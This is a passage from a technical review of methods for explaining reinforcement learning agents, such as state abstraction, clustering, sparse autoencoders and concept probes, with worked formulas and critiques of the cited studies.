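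The follow-up *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) added answers to "why not" questions. The method changes the action in states that CAPS marks as critical, and reports the number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. At least 68.2 percent of participants felt more confident in their understanding after asking three such questions. This figure measures only confidence, which is easier to raise than understanding.

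In CAPS, people supply the statements, but the clustering doesn't use them. Other methods use such statements to form the groups. Saulières lists nine works that replace a policy with a graph, five of which compute abstract states. Three of those five rely on statements that someone defined in advance. Their abstract states are readable from the start, but they can't reveal distinctions that the statements leave out.

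### Is it circular to group by action?

APG Gen and CAPS both use the agent's action to form groups of states, then use those groups to explain the action. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, object that this is circular. If an abstract state is defined as a set of states in which the agent fires the main engine, then saying that the agent fires the engine because it is in that abstract state explains nothing.

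The objection is right about that sentence, but it doesn't rule out every explanation based on such a group. One can check whether a new state is "low and falling faster than 0.48" without knowing what the agent will do there. If the agent fires the main engine in 95 percent of the new states that fit this description and in 10 percent of those that don't, the description is informative, even though the action helped to form the group. Image classifiers also learn from the correct labels during training, and nobody considers their later predictions circular. The appropriate test is to predict the action from the description alone, in states that weren't used to form the groups.

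APG Gen can fail this test because its descriptions can omit a feature that completely determines the agent's action. Topin and Veloso describe an abstract state by the features on which the algorithm split. They show that a recorded state belongs to the abstract state if and only if it has the same values on these features and the agent takes the same action there. A feature that completely determines the action has the same value throughout each action group, so its importance is 0 and APG Gen never splits on it.

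In the example with the tilts, the feature "tilts to the right" is 0 in every state where the agent fires engine A and 1 in every state where it fires engine B. APG Gen would leave this feature out of both descriptions. Changing it would switch the engine, yet Topin and Veloso write that the agent is oblivious to changes in the features that a description omits.

The remedy is to add the feature values that all states in a group share. Topin and Veloso's own example seems to require this. They describe one abstract state as the agent having items 2 and 3, the ingredients of the final item. The agent makes the final item in all of these states, and their value is always 0, so APG Gen had nothing to split, and the description can only come from what the states share. Some shared values will be coincidences of the sample, but one can drop each in turn and check whether the remaining description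 still predicts the action.

The objection applies less to the edges of the graph. For example, the claim that a craft usually goes from "high and drifting" to "low and centred" describes what the agent's actions lead to. It does not follow from the definition of either group, and it can turn out to be false.

### Grouping by the variables the policy depends on

Bekkemoen and Langseth instead group states by which variables matter for the policy's decision. Their method, ASAP, gives each state variable a weight between 0 and 1, called its attention. States in the same group have approximately the same weights.

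To find out whether a variable matters, ASAP moves it towards its value in a baseline state. If s is the state and g the list of attention weights, the masked state is

ŝ = g × s + (1 − g) × baseline

where the multiplication applies to each variable separately. Take Mountain Car, an environment in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The baseline is the start, with position −0.5 and velocity 0. Suppose the car is at position −0.3 with velocity 0.04, and the weights are 0 for position and 1 for velocity. The masked state then has position −0.5 and velocity 0.04. If the policy gives each action the same probability as before, it can do without the position in this state. With a weight of 0.5 for position, the masked position would be −0.4.

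One neural network assigns each state to groups with certain probabilities, and another layer turns these probabilities into attention weights. ASAP trains both to minimize the following sum over all recorded states:

‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖² + λ₁ × KL(p ‖ u) + λ₂ × ‖g‖₁

The first term measures how much masking changes the action probabilities. In the second, u is the list of group probabilities for a state, and p is a sharpened version of it. For two groups of equal size and u = (0.8, 0.2), squaring and rescaling gives p = (0.94, 0.06). KL measures how much two distributions differ, so this term pushes each state towards a single group. The sharpening also accounts for group size, to prevent one group from absorbing all the states. The third term adds up the attention weights, which favours explanations with few variables.

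ASAP requires a differentiable policy that outputs action probabilities, and recorded states whose variables have understandable meanings. The user must choose the baseline, the two λ's and the number of groups. Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by running the method several times and inspecting the results. They used 5 each for Mountain Car and Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 10 each for Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot), and 11 for Flappy Bird.

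To test the groups, they assigned one action to each group and used these assignments in place of the policy. They did the same with groups that K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, produced from other information about the states. The table below gives the rounded average returns, where higher is better.

| Basis of the groups | Mountain Car | Cart Pole | Acrobot | Flappy Bird | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
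| Original policy | −114 | 500 | −73 | 480 | 306 |
| State variables | −200 | 44 | −500 | 2 | 51 |
| V | −200 | 9 | −500 | 2 | 14 |
| Activations | −114 | 201 | −89 | 2 | 310 |
| ASAP | −133 | 500 | −96 | 458 | 338 |

Grouping by value alone (V) fails in all five environments, with the worst possible scores in Mountain Car and Acrobot, as one would expect if states of equal value often require different actions. Grouping by activations (here, the outputs of the policy network's second-to-last layer) does slightly better than ASAP in Mountain Car and Acrobot but far worse in Flappy Bird, where a single badly timed flap ends the game. The comparison may somewhat favour ASAP, because Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by inspecting the groups, and another number might have suited the other methods better.

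The groups were less distinct as regions of the state space. The silhouette score measures how much closer a state is to its own group than to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. ASAP scored between 0.06 and 0.23, which was first or second among the methods that didn't cluster the state variables directly, but its groups still overlap a great deal. Masking the states barely affected the original policy's returns, as expected, because the first term of the objective trains for this.

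This first term also reintroduces the action, because the policy influences the clustering indirectly through the attention weights, as Bekkemoen and Langseth acknowledge. ASAP therefore reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. Still, the objective doesn't force each group to have a single action. The actions for two cars with velocities of 0.04 and −0.04 could both depend only on velocity, yet accelerate the cars in opposite directions. So it is at least partly an empirical finding that most groups had one main action.

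The baseline also makes the weights easy to misread. A weight of 0 means only that replacing a variable with its starting value does not change the action. In one Mountain Car group, both weights are about 0 because the policy acts there as it does at the start. The policy may still depend on these variables, since a change to some third position might well alter the action. Running ASAP again with a different baseline would show which weights depend on that choice.

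### Grouping by where the policy leads

A group can also contain states with different actions, as long as they are stages of the same part of the task. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states connected by likely paths, then select the states through which the agent leaves each group. They call the groups meta-states and the selected states strategic states, which act as intermediate goals.

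The method gives each step between two states a length of −log(p), where p is the probability of moving from the first state to the second in a single step under the policy. Adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is the most likely one. For example, two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.72 and a total length of 0.33, which is shorter than a direct step with a probability of 0.5 and a length of 0.69.

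Luss and colleagues use these paths to give each state coordinates, by a technique called spectral clustering, so that states with likely connections end up close together. They then search for groups Φ that minimize the sum of

(distance from s to the centre of Φ)² − η × C(s, Φ)

over all states s. C(s, Φ) is the number of most likely paths that start elsewhere in Φ, end outside it, and pass through s. Suppose a room has 25 squares, there are 80 squares outside, and the agent always leaves by the same door. All paths from the other 24 squares pass through the door, so its count is 24 × 80 = 1,920, while the count for a far corner is 0. A state with a high count is pulled into the group it serves as an exit, even if it has few connections there.

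The algorithm scores a set of strategic states by their total counts, minus a penalty for states that are close to each other. It adds states one at a time and stops when another would improve the score by less than 10 percent. The user sets the number of groups, η, and the strength of the penalty. Luss and colleagues report that the results were stable for η up to 5, and they chose the number of groups according to what people could understand.

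Luss and colleagues' clearest example is Four Rooms, an 11 × 11 grid with walls and doors. The method was not given the locations of the walls, but its four groups matched the rooms almost exactly, and the doors became the strategic states. In two of the rooms, the first strategic state was the door that leads directly to the room with the goal. Grouping the same squares by action gives scattered patches that are hard to describe. In a user study, people recognized a policy's aim more often from the method's explanations than from rules grouped by action.

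Computing paths between all states is impractical in larger environments, so the method uses only the states within N steps of a chosen starting state, which makes the explanation local. In Door-Key, where the agent must go through a door to reach a goal, N was 6. With a locked door, the strategic states showed the agent looking for the key and then picking it up. With an unlocked door, they showed it facing the door and then going through. In a small version of Pacman with N = 8, a policy trained to eat food and a policy trained to hunt the ghost had different strategic states. This is better evidence that the goals come from the policy, because the game is otherwise the same.

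The algorithm outputs only the states, and the phrases "looking for the key" and "facing the door" are people's interpretations of pictures. A limited N can also make a state look like a goal when the agent has no such goal. Luss and colleagues note that a local explanation restricts how close the agent can get to the key, so the best state within reach may be the last useful one before the boundary. A strategic state that moves further along the route each time N increases is probably an effect of the boundary, because a real intermediate goal, such as a door, should stay where it is.

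Explaining an action with these groups isn't circular, because the groups don't specify the next action, but this also means they can't explain it alone. In one room of Four Rooms, the agent moves up in some squares and sideways in others. Luss and colleagues suggest combining information about groups and actions, for example by telling people that the agent will go two steps up and three to the right to reach a door.

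### Splitting until a linear policy fits

Single actions are a poor summary when the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as how hard to push. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) divides the state space into regions and uses a simple linear formula to imitate the policy in each one. Two states count as alike if the same formula works for both.

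Each region has a centre, and a state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest, an arrangement known as a Voronoi partition. The method begins with one region and repeatedly runs the original policy, fitting a linear formula to its actions in each region. At regular intervals, it goes through a recorded run and adds up the error within each region. If the average error exceeds a limit and the current state is far enough from the region's centre, that state becomes the centre of a new region. The method also merges neighbouring regions whose formulas have become nearly identical. In the last phase, it keeps the regions fixed and only improves the formulas.

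The inputs are a trained policy and an environment to run it in. The user also sets the error limit, the minimum distance, the threshold for merging, and the schedule. Deproost and colleagues say they found these values ad hoc. The two environments needed very different values, with a minimum distance of 0.3 in one and 0.04 in the other.

The first environment, SimpleGoal, is a 1-by-1 square with a goal in one corner and a pit in the middle. The best partition had 13 regions. Over 85 separate runs of the method, the linear policies averaged a return of 12.7, against 16.6 for the original policy. The medians were closer, at 15.4 and 17.0, because most of the loss came from a minority of very bad episodes. The linear policies failed to avoid the pit from several places near it. The pit is only 0.2 wide, so a minimum distance of 0.3 may have kept the regions around it too coarse. An average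 error over all states would hardly reveal these failures, so there is good reason to examine the worst episodes separately.

In a version of Mountain Car with continuous force, the best partition had 32 regions, and the linear policies matched the original, with mean returns of 93.53 and 93.48. Deproost and colleagues also report a higher median for the linear policies, but their table gives identical medians and quartiles for both. Their stated outlier limits imply a lower quartile of about 93.6 for the linear policies, which is above the original's median of 93.48, so the table probably contains a copying error, but the difference is too small to matter either way.

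It is less clear that the result explains much. Thirty-two regions with two coordinates and three coefficients each come to 160 numbers. A person can get the car up the hill with one rule, which is to push in the direction it is already moving. The coefficients are also easy to misread. Deproost and colleagues treat them as indicating how important each variable is, and in one region the force is

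−0.435 × position + 0.738 × velocity + 0.965

Velocity has the larger coefficient, but it only ranges from −0.07 to 0.07, which changes the force by 0.10 at most. Position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, which changes it by up to 0.78. Comparing the variables' effects therefore requires multiplying each coefficient by its variable's range within the region.

The units also affect the regions themselves, unlike the thresholds in the variance method. Deproost and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in each variable. A car at position −0.5 with velocity 0.07 is therefore 0.14 from a car at the same position with velocity −0.07, but 0.20 from a car at position −0.3 with velocity 0.07. The car moving in the opposite direction counts as more similar, although it usually needs the opposite push. Rescaling the variables would help, but the scale would then have to be set by hand too.

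Deproost and colleagues point out that the regions are hard to interpret because the boundary of each depends on where the other centres are. For example, "closer to point 7 than to any other point" is a yes-or-no property of a state, but it is hard to understand. They recommend that future versions use boundaries that each depend on a single variable, as decision trees do.

Another way to make such regions readable is to show their centres as examples. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, trained policies that compare the current state with a few prototype states and blend the actions attached to them. The prototypes are always states the agent has encountered. When training could adjust them freely, the policies became much harder to interpret. Ten prototypes were enough for a simulated four-legged robot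 with 28 state variables to walk. The method trains new policies and doesn't explain an existing agent. Usefully, the policy falls back on a default action when a state is far from every prototype, which shows that the situation is unfamiliar. A Voronoi partition gives no such signal because it assigns every state to a region.

Both methods depend on a meaningful distance between states. Deproost and colleagues warn that "nearest point" loses its meaning when there are many variables, and Akrour and colleagues leave finding a suitable distance for images to future work. Pixel differences are a poor measure for game screens, because two screens that differ in thousands of pixels can require the same action, while a change of a few pixels can require the opposite one.

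## Extracting concepts from a network's activations

An interval on a single number means little when the state is an image or a board. In Sokoban, for example, an agent pushes boxes onto targets on a board of 8 × 8 squares. Each square is in one of seven conditions, such as "wall" or "box on a target", so the board takes 448 numbers to write out as zeros and ones. These numbers have no range to divide into intervals, and no single one shows whether a box is stuck in a corner.

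The agent's network has already solved part of this problem, because it has to turn these numbers into an action. In a deep Q-network for Atari games, the last hidden layer has 512 activations, and each action value is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. If h(s) is the list of activations in state s, and w is the list of weights for action a, then

|Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖

Two states with nearly identical activations therefore have nearly identical action values, even if their pixels are very different. This is the main reason to look for concepts in the activations, although states with distant activations can also have the same action values. Researchers run the agent, record the activations of one layer, find structure in them, and then examine the states to see what that structure corresponds to.

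The bound is only useful for small distances. When Bekkemoen and Langseth clustered activations, the clusters did well in Mountain Car but failed completely in Flappy Bird. A cluster can easily be wide enough to contain both states where the bird must flap and states where it must not.

### Clusters of video game frames

Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor made an early attempt in *Graying the Black Box* (2016). They used t-SNE to map the activations of deep Q-networks trained on Atari games. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities, which are high for close neighbours, and then places the points on a plane so that the probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. To interpret the maps, Zahavy and his co-authors defined features by hand for each game.

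Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, point out weaknesses of this approach. The map changes with the random seed and the sample of states, and a person has to find the clusters by eye. Atari games also repeat the same scenes, so frames with the same meaning tend to have similar pixels, and the map can't show whether meaning or pixels brought them together. Zhang et al. therefore used Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels, so that the same kind of situation appears in many layouts.

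Their method adds a clustering module to the agent while it trains:

1. The usual network turns a frame into a list of features.
2. A small second network, with layers of 128 and 2 neurons, maps these features to a point on a plane.
3. Eight further points on the plane, the codebook, serve as cluster centres. The frame receives the number k of the nearest one.
4. The number k goes back into the features from which the policy chooses its action.

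The training loss is

L = L_RL + c × (500 × L_map + L_code)

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. L_map keeps neighbours together when the features shrink to two dimensions. For this, the method computes the similarity of each pair of states in a batch as

(1 + distance²/20)^(−10.5)

This gives 0.60 for a distance of 1, 0.15 for a distance of 2, and 0.002 for a distance of 4. Dividing each value by the total over all pairs gives a share p for the original features, and the same calculation on the plane gives a share q. The loss is −Σ p log q, which is smallest when the two sets of shares agree. L_code is the squared distance from each state's point to its nearest codebook point, and it moves only the codebook points. The factor c grows with the agent's score and reaches 1 at 80 percent of the highest possible score, because the features don't form clear groups while the agent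 still plays badly.

The agents scored about as well as agents without the module. In Ninja, where the agent jumps across ledges towards a mushroom at the far right, one cluster contains frames in which the agent walks along a ledge before jumping to a higher one. In another cluster, the next ledge is level or lower. The layouts within a cluster differ, so similar pixels alone don't explain the grouping. One of the eight clusters mixes two situations, and Zhang and colleagues had to choose the number of clusters themselves. Fifteen paid evaluators watched clips sorted by cluster and rated statements such as "the clips of each cluster consistently display the same skill being performed". The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5, which would be more informative if compared with ratings for clips sorted at random.

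The most useful finding concerns the cluster in which the agent heads for the mushroom. Zhang and colleagues compared the frames just before and just after the agent entered this cluster. The new element was the wall at the right edge, not the mushroom. In another episode, the agent walked back and forth on the ledge for a long time with no mushroom in view, without leaving the cluster. The agent seems to have learned the wrong cue, but the evidence is only a few frames, and erasing the wall from a frame would be a more direct test.

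Zhang and colleagues' t-SNE maps only partly support their conclusion that agents form such clusters by themselves. An ordinary agent's features were spread out without clear clusters, and distinct clusters appeared only for the agent with the module. Zhang and colleagues also explain that the extra loss makes the clusters denser, even in the original features. The clusters are therefore partly a product of the method, and the method explains an agent trained for the purpose. Explaining an existing agent requires freezing its network and clustering afterwards, as Prism does.

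### Learned codes for stages of a task

*InfoCon* (Liu, Luo and Yang, 2024) also uses a codebook, in this case to split recordings of a robot arm into successive stages, such as grasping a peg and aligning it with a hole. The recordings are task demonstrations and involve no reinforcement learning agent, but the procedure would also work on an agent's recorded behaviour.

An encoder network turns the state at time t, together with the earlier states and actions, into a list of numbers z. There are K trainable vectors α₁ to α_K, one per concept. The probability of concept k is

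p(k) = exp(cos(z, αₖ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, αⱼ)/T)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and T is a constant. Suppose that K is 3, the cosines are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and T is 0.1. The probabilities are then 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003, and the moment goes to the first concept. A larger T would make the probabilities more even without changing the winner. Consecutive moments with the same concept form a segment.

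So far, nothing makes the segments meaningful. The training loss does this by rewarding four properties:

- The concept and the current state together predict the state at the end of the segment, such as a gripper closed around a cube.
- The concept defines a score that is high for states inside its segments and low for states outside them.
- The direction in which this score rises fastest helps to predict the next action.
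- The assignment is confident, with most of the probability on one concept.

Liu and colleagues report that, in four simulated tasks, robot policies trained with guidance from these segments did about as well as policies guided by stages that people had marked. This is good evidence that the stages are useful for learning, but weaker evidence about what any particular policy distinguishes, because the encoder is a separate network that takes raw states as input. Giving it an agent's activations instead would bring the method closer to explaining that agent.

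An older method does start from agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomez, Quijano and Giraldo, 2020) first trains policies for several tasks, then groups states into concepts so that, once the concept and task are known, the state adds as little as possible to predicting the action. In its example, a traveller with a rental car can take a short route with a fuel station or a longer one with a charging point. Every car should take the short route to a nearby city, but electric cars should take the longer route to a distant one. Considering only the nearby trip would put all cars in one group, while considering both trips separates out the concept "electric". Using several tasks thus remedies a weakness of grouping by action, which merges states that need the same action for different reasons. However, most agents that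 need explaining have learned only one task.

A code of this kind allows only one concept at a time. A lander can be falling fast, tilted and near the ground all at once, and a codebook would need a separate entry for every such combination. Eight concepts that can hold in any combination would need up to 256 entries, one for each abstract state.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations as a sum of features, any number of which can be present at once. Let x be a list of d activations. The encoder computes m numbers, the code, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

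z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = b′ + Σᵢ zᵢuᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each feature i has a direction uᵢ, which is a list of d numbers with length 1, and zᵢ is the strength of the feature in the current state. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second makes the code sparse, meaning that most of its entries are 0 in any one state. (The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise double every uᵢ and halve every zᵢ, which would reduce the penalty without changing anything else.)

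The code's width m is usually larger than d because a network can represent more quantities than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons. "Falling fast" adds (1, 0) to their activations, "tilted" adds (0, 1), and "near the ground" adds (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active both when the craft is falling fast and when it is near the ground, so it has no single meaning, and neither does the second. This overlap is called superposition. The code needs three features to separate the three quantities.

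The autoencoder needs a penalty on its features as well as extra width. A craft that is only near the ground has the activations (0.6, 0.8), which the autoencoder can rebuild exactly from 0.6 of the first direction and 0.8 of the second, or from 1 of the third. The penalty is 1.4λ for the first option and λ for the second, so training favours the option with a single meaning. But this depends on which quantities occur together. If every fast fall in the sample were also a tilted one, the two would always add (1, 1) together. The penalty would be 2λ for two separate features and 1.41λ for a single feature in the diagonal direction. The autoencoder would then merge "falling fast" and "tilted" into one feature, even if the network treats them separately. As with value-based thresholds, the choice of recorded states affects which concepts are found.

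A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the code contains what the policy needs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for OpenVLA and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Both policies learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards, but the method needs only activations, so it also applies to policies trained with rewards. Instead of using the penalty, Jin and colleagues kept the strongest features, an average of 64 per list of activations. They then ran each policy with the activations of one layer replaced by their reconstruction.

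| Policy and layer | Share of variance reconstructed | Success, original policy | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 16 | 0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to how OpenVLA outputs actions. Each action consists of seven choices among 256 steps each, so a small error can shift a choice to another step, and such errors add up as the arm moves. The share of variance a code captures is also a poor guide to whether it keeps what the policy needs. If one activation has a variance of 1,000 and a hundred others have 0.01 each, a code that captures only the first scores 0.999, although the policy may depend on the rest.

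The number of features in an autoencoder can also be misleading. The autoencoder for layer 16 of OpenVLA has 32,768 features for 4,096 activations, but only 3.1 percent of the features were ever active. That is about 1,000, far fewer than the activations they are supposed to untangle.

### Guessing a hidden rule

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, added a term to the loss that encourages the code to retain what matters for the action. Their agent plays the Game of Hidden Rules. It has to sort nine objects into four buckets, and the environment accepts or rejects each move according to a rule that the agent never sees. In this study, published in July 2026, there were two possible rules:

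| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The two rules differ on every shape, so one rejected move is enough to identify the right rule. The agent is a small transformer that receives the board and up to eight earlier rounds with their outcomes. It first learned to make valid moves by imitating a program, then learned to play well through reinforcement learning. It often starts by playing as if rule 2 applied and switches after a rejection.

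With ℓ for the scores that the policy gives to the possible actions, the loss of the autoencoder is

‖x − x̂‖² + β Σᵢ zᵢ + 0.1 × ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

G is a linear function, trained along with the autoencoder, that predicts the scores from the code. A feature that matters for the action can now reduce the loss even if it contributes little to the reconstruction.

To find out what the features correspond to, Tan and colleagues compared them with concepts such as "the agent chooses a circle" and "the agent chooses bucket 2". A feature's precision for a concept is the share of decisions with that concept among those where the feature is active. A feature active in 50 decisions, 45 of which involve a circle, has a precision of 0.9 for "circle". For each concept, they then took all features with a precision of at least 0.8 and measured recall, the share of the concept's decisions in which at least one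 of these features was active. In 10,000 held-out samples, average recall was 0.785 for the four shapes and 1.000 for the four buckets.

The perfect score for buckets is less impressive than it looks. When at least one of the selected features was active, the policy had chosen the corresponding bucket only 51.3 percent of the time, although each feature by itself was right at least 80 percent of the time. This can happen when features agree on their hits but not on their errors. Suppose ten features are each active in ten decisions, and all ten share the same eight correct decisions but have two different errors each. Together, the features are active in 28 decisions and right in 8, or 29 percent. With four equally common buckets, picking decisions at random would be right about 25 percent of the time. The features selected for shapes did better together, at 72.2 percent. Some of the success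 with buckets is also built in, because the bucket is part of the action and the extra term trains the code to predict the action. Training a second autoencoder without that term would show how much.

Some individual features are more persuasive. One is active at the start of an episode when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1, and about half of these moves succeed, as expected from a guess between two rules. Another is active when the agent puts a square in bucket 2, which is correct only under rule 1, and these moves consistently succeed. The first feature seems to mark a guess and the second a move based on evidence. This distinction can't be found by partitioning the board, because it depends on what happened earlier in the episode. Still, these examples are hand-picked from thousands of features (one is number 8720) for only 256 activations. The descriptions also rest on the 64 decisions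 in which each feature was most active, and a feature can mean something else when it is weakly active.

### Latent concepts in cooperating agents

Thousands of features are too many for a person to read. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) instead trains agents with a small, fixed number of concept slots. The agents play cooperative games in which each observes only part of the situation.

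Each agent's network summarizes what the agent has observed and done so far, and fills K slots from this summary. For each slot, it computes one vector for the case that the concept is present, c⁺, another for the case that it is absent, c⁻, and a probability of presence p. The content of the slot is

c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

The action values depend only on a weighted sum of the slots. The weights come from a shared context, computed from the slots of all agents, and from how well an agent's slots combine with those of its teammates. Two further losses tie the slots to the game by training one decoder to rebuild each agent's observation from its slots and another to rebuild the full game state from the shared context. To encourage exploration, the agents receive an extra reward when the next slot contents are hard to predict.

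Sun and colleagues compared 8, 16 and 24 slots in StarCraft battles. With 8 slots, performance dropped sharply on a difficult map, while using 24 made little difference on small maps. A set of slots small enough for people to read can therefore be too small for good play. To interpret the slots, they measured how strongly each slot affected the reconstruction of each part of the observation, and matched every part with a different slot. In one battle, the slot matched with one enemy became much more active just as the team began a counter-attack.

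These slots are concepts only in a loose sense. They are not yes-or-no properties, since p can take any value between 0 and 1. More importantly, c⁺ and c⁻ are computed afresh in every state, so a slot with p = 1 can have different contents in two states, and p alone won't show the difference. The matching also assigns a slot to every part of the observation, even if all slots affect that part about equally. The changes in coordination that Sun and colleagues describe are also small. In the same battle, one agent's dependence on a particular teammate rose to 0.541, where an even split between two teammates would be 0.5.

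### New concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search over possible continuations, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues tried to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations. They predicted many of them accurately, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The concepts became predictable around the stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. This kind of test can only find concepts that people already have, because someone must supply the list of concepts to test.

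Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people might not have. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations of a layer, and find it by solving

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to the constraints that define the concept

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimizing it favours directions that involve few neurons. A constraint could require positions along the continuation AlphaZero chooses to score higher in the direction v than positions along a continuation it rejects. The resulting concept describes a plan over several moves, which may not be recognizable from a single position. This search misses concepts that the network doesn't represent linearly.

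Schut and colleagues then filtered the directions, keeping a concept only if another AI agent with no prior knowledge of it could learn it and use it to solve a task. The concept also had to contain information present in the network's activations for AlphaZero's own games but missing from those for human games. They turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

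All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions to other examples. Some of the improvement could come from practice with this type of puzzle, since the study had only four players and compared them with their own earlier results. The concepts are also not always entirely new. Schut and colleagues found that they often combine familiar chess ideas, though in ways that depart from traditional principles. Even so, the study is the best evidence here that an induced concept can be intelligible without having a name, since the grandmasters learned from examples and nobody had to put the concept into words first.

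### Concepts that depend on what the agent will do

Many concepts from activations concern the agent's next steps, such as "about to jump to a higher ledge" or "chooses bucket 2". They don't fit the definition of a concept as a function of the state, because they also depend on the agent. For example, if a board's shortest solution takes four moves, "this board will be solved within five moves" is 1 for an agent that plays those four moves and 0 for one that wanders around for several moves first. By contrast, "this board can be solved within five moves" depends only on the board and the rules.

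Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied concepts of this kind in a Sokoban agent. They chose the concepts themselves instead of inducing them. One concept gives, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never" if the agent won't step there again. Another gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again. Both concepts have five possible values, but one can split each into five yes-or-no concepts.

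To find out whether the network represents these concepts, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one of the five values from the activations. The agent's network has 32 activations per square in each layer, so a probe needs only 160 weights. The macro F1 score is a fairer measure than accuracy here, because a probe that always predicted "never" would be right for more than four fifths of the squares. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each value, then averages over the five values. For the agent's own movements, the probes score about 0.85 in the last layer, compared with 0.23 for probes that receive only the contents of the square.

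We can repair the definition by writing the concept as c(s, π), a function of both the state and the policy. Once an agent is trained, π is fixed and the concept is again a function of the state, with two complications. First, the Sokoban agent has a memory, so its next moves can depend on earlier boards as well as the present one, and s must include the contents of that memory. Second, if the policy or the environment is random, the same state can lead to different futures, so the state determines only a probability for the concept's value. Bush and colleagues mostly avoided the second problem because Sokoban's rules are deterministic and their trained agent always takes its highest-scoring action.

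This makes such concepts harder to transfer between agents than thresholds. The cut at −0.48 on a lander's vertical velocity also came from one agent's value function, but anyone can apply it to a craft flown by another agent. A statement about future moves has to be evaluated again for each agent and after any further training. When Bush and colleagues examined the agent at different stages of training, they recorded new behaviour and trained new probes at every stage because the correct answers had changed with the policy.

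Bekkemoen and Langseth's objection of circularity applies here too, because the concept already contains the action. The finding is still informative because the network represents the route before the agent takes it, and the route depends on this representation. Bush and colleagues tested this dependence in 200 levels, each with a short path and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short path, and the direction for the appropriate movement at the start of the long path. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 percent for random directions. For box routes, the success rate was 56 to 81 percent.

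Changing the activations that represent "a box is on this target" makes the representation false, because the box stays where it is. But if someone changes the activations that represent "the agent will step here from above" and the agent responds, the statement becomes true. Labels recorded before the intervention then no longer apply, so anyone measuring a probe's accuracy afterwards has to observe the agent's behaviour again.

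A concept about the future can be well defined and still have little to do with how the agent chooses its actions. Bush and colleagues also probed for the action that the agent will take one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights each and did only slightly better than probes that received the board. The agent seems to plan in terms of squares and directions rather than a numbered list of moves. The concept "this board will be solved within five moves" would have to pass the same test before it could help explain the agent. If it failed, the network might still represent it in a form that no linear probe can read.

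## Describing neurons with formulas built from concepts

A formula of atomic concepts can also describe what a single neuron in the agent's network responds to. Jiang and colleagues produce such formulas for deep Q-networks, using the intervals they cut with the value function. Their method comes from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which introduced it for an image classifier and for a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The best single label for one neuron in the image classifier was "bullring", but a ten-term formula showed that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general, such as pitches and tennis courts, though not to football fields.

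### Scoring formulas and searching for the best one

Jiang and colleagues examine the last hidden layer, from which the network computes the action values. They count a neuron as active in a state if its activation is above 0. A formula is also either true or false in each state, so they can measure the match by Jaccard similarity:

J = (states where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of these holds)

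Suppose a neuron is active in 100 states, a formula is true in 120, and both hold in 90. At least one holds in 100 + 120 − 90 = 130 states, so J = 90/130 = 0.69. A score of 1 means the neuron is active exactly when the formula is true. Image researchers call the same score intersection over union.

There are too many formulas to score them all quickly, so the method uses a beam search:

1. Start with all the atomic concepts as candidates.
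2. Join each candidate to each atomic concept, once with "and" and once with "or". Also negate each candidate.
3. Score the results and keep the best 10.
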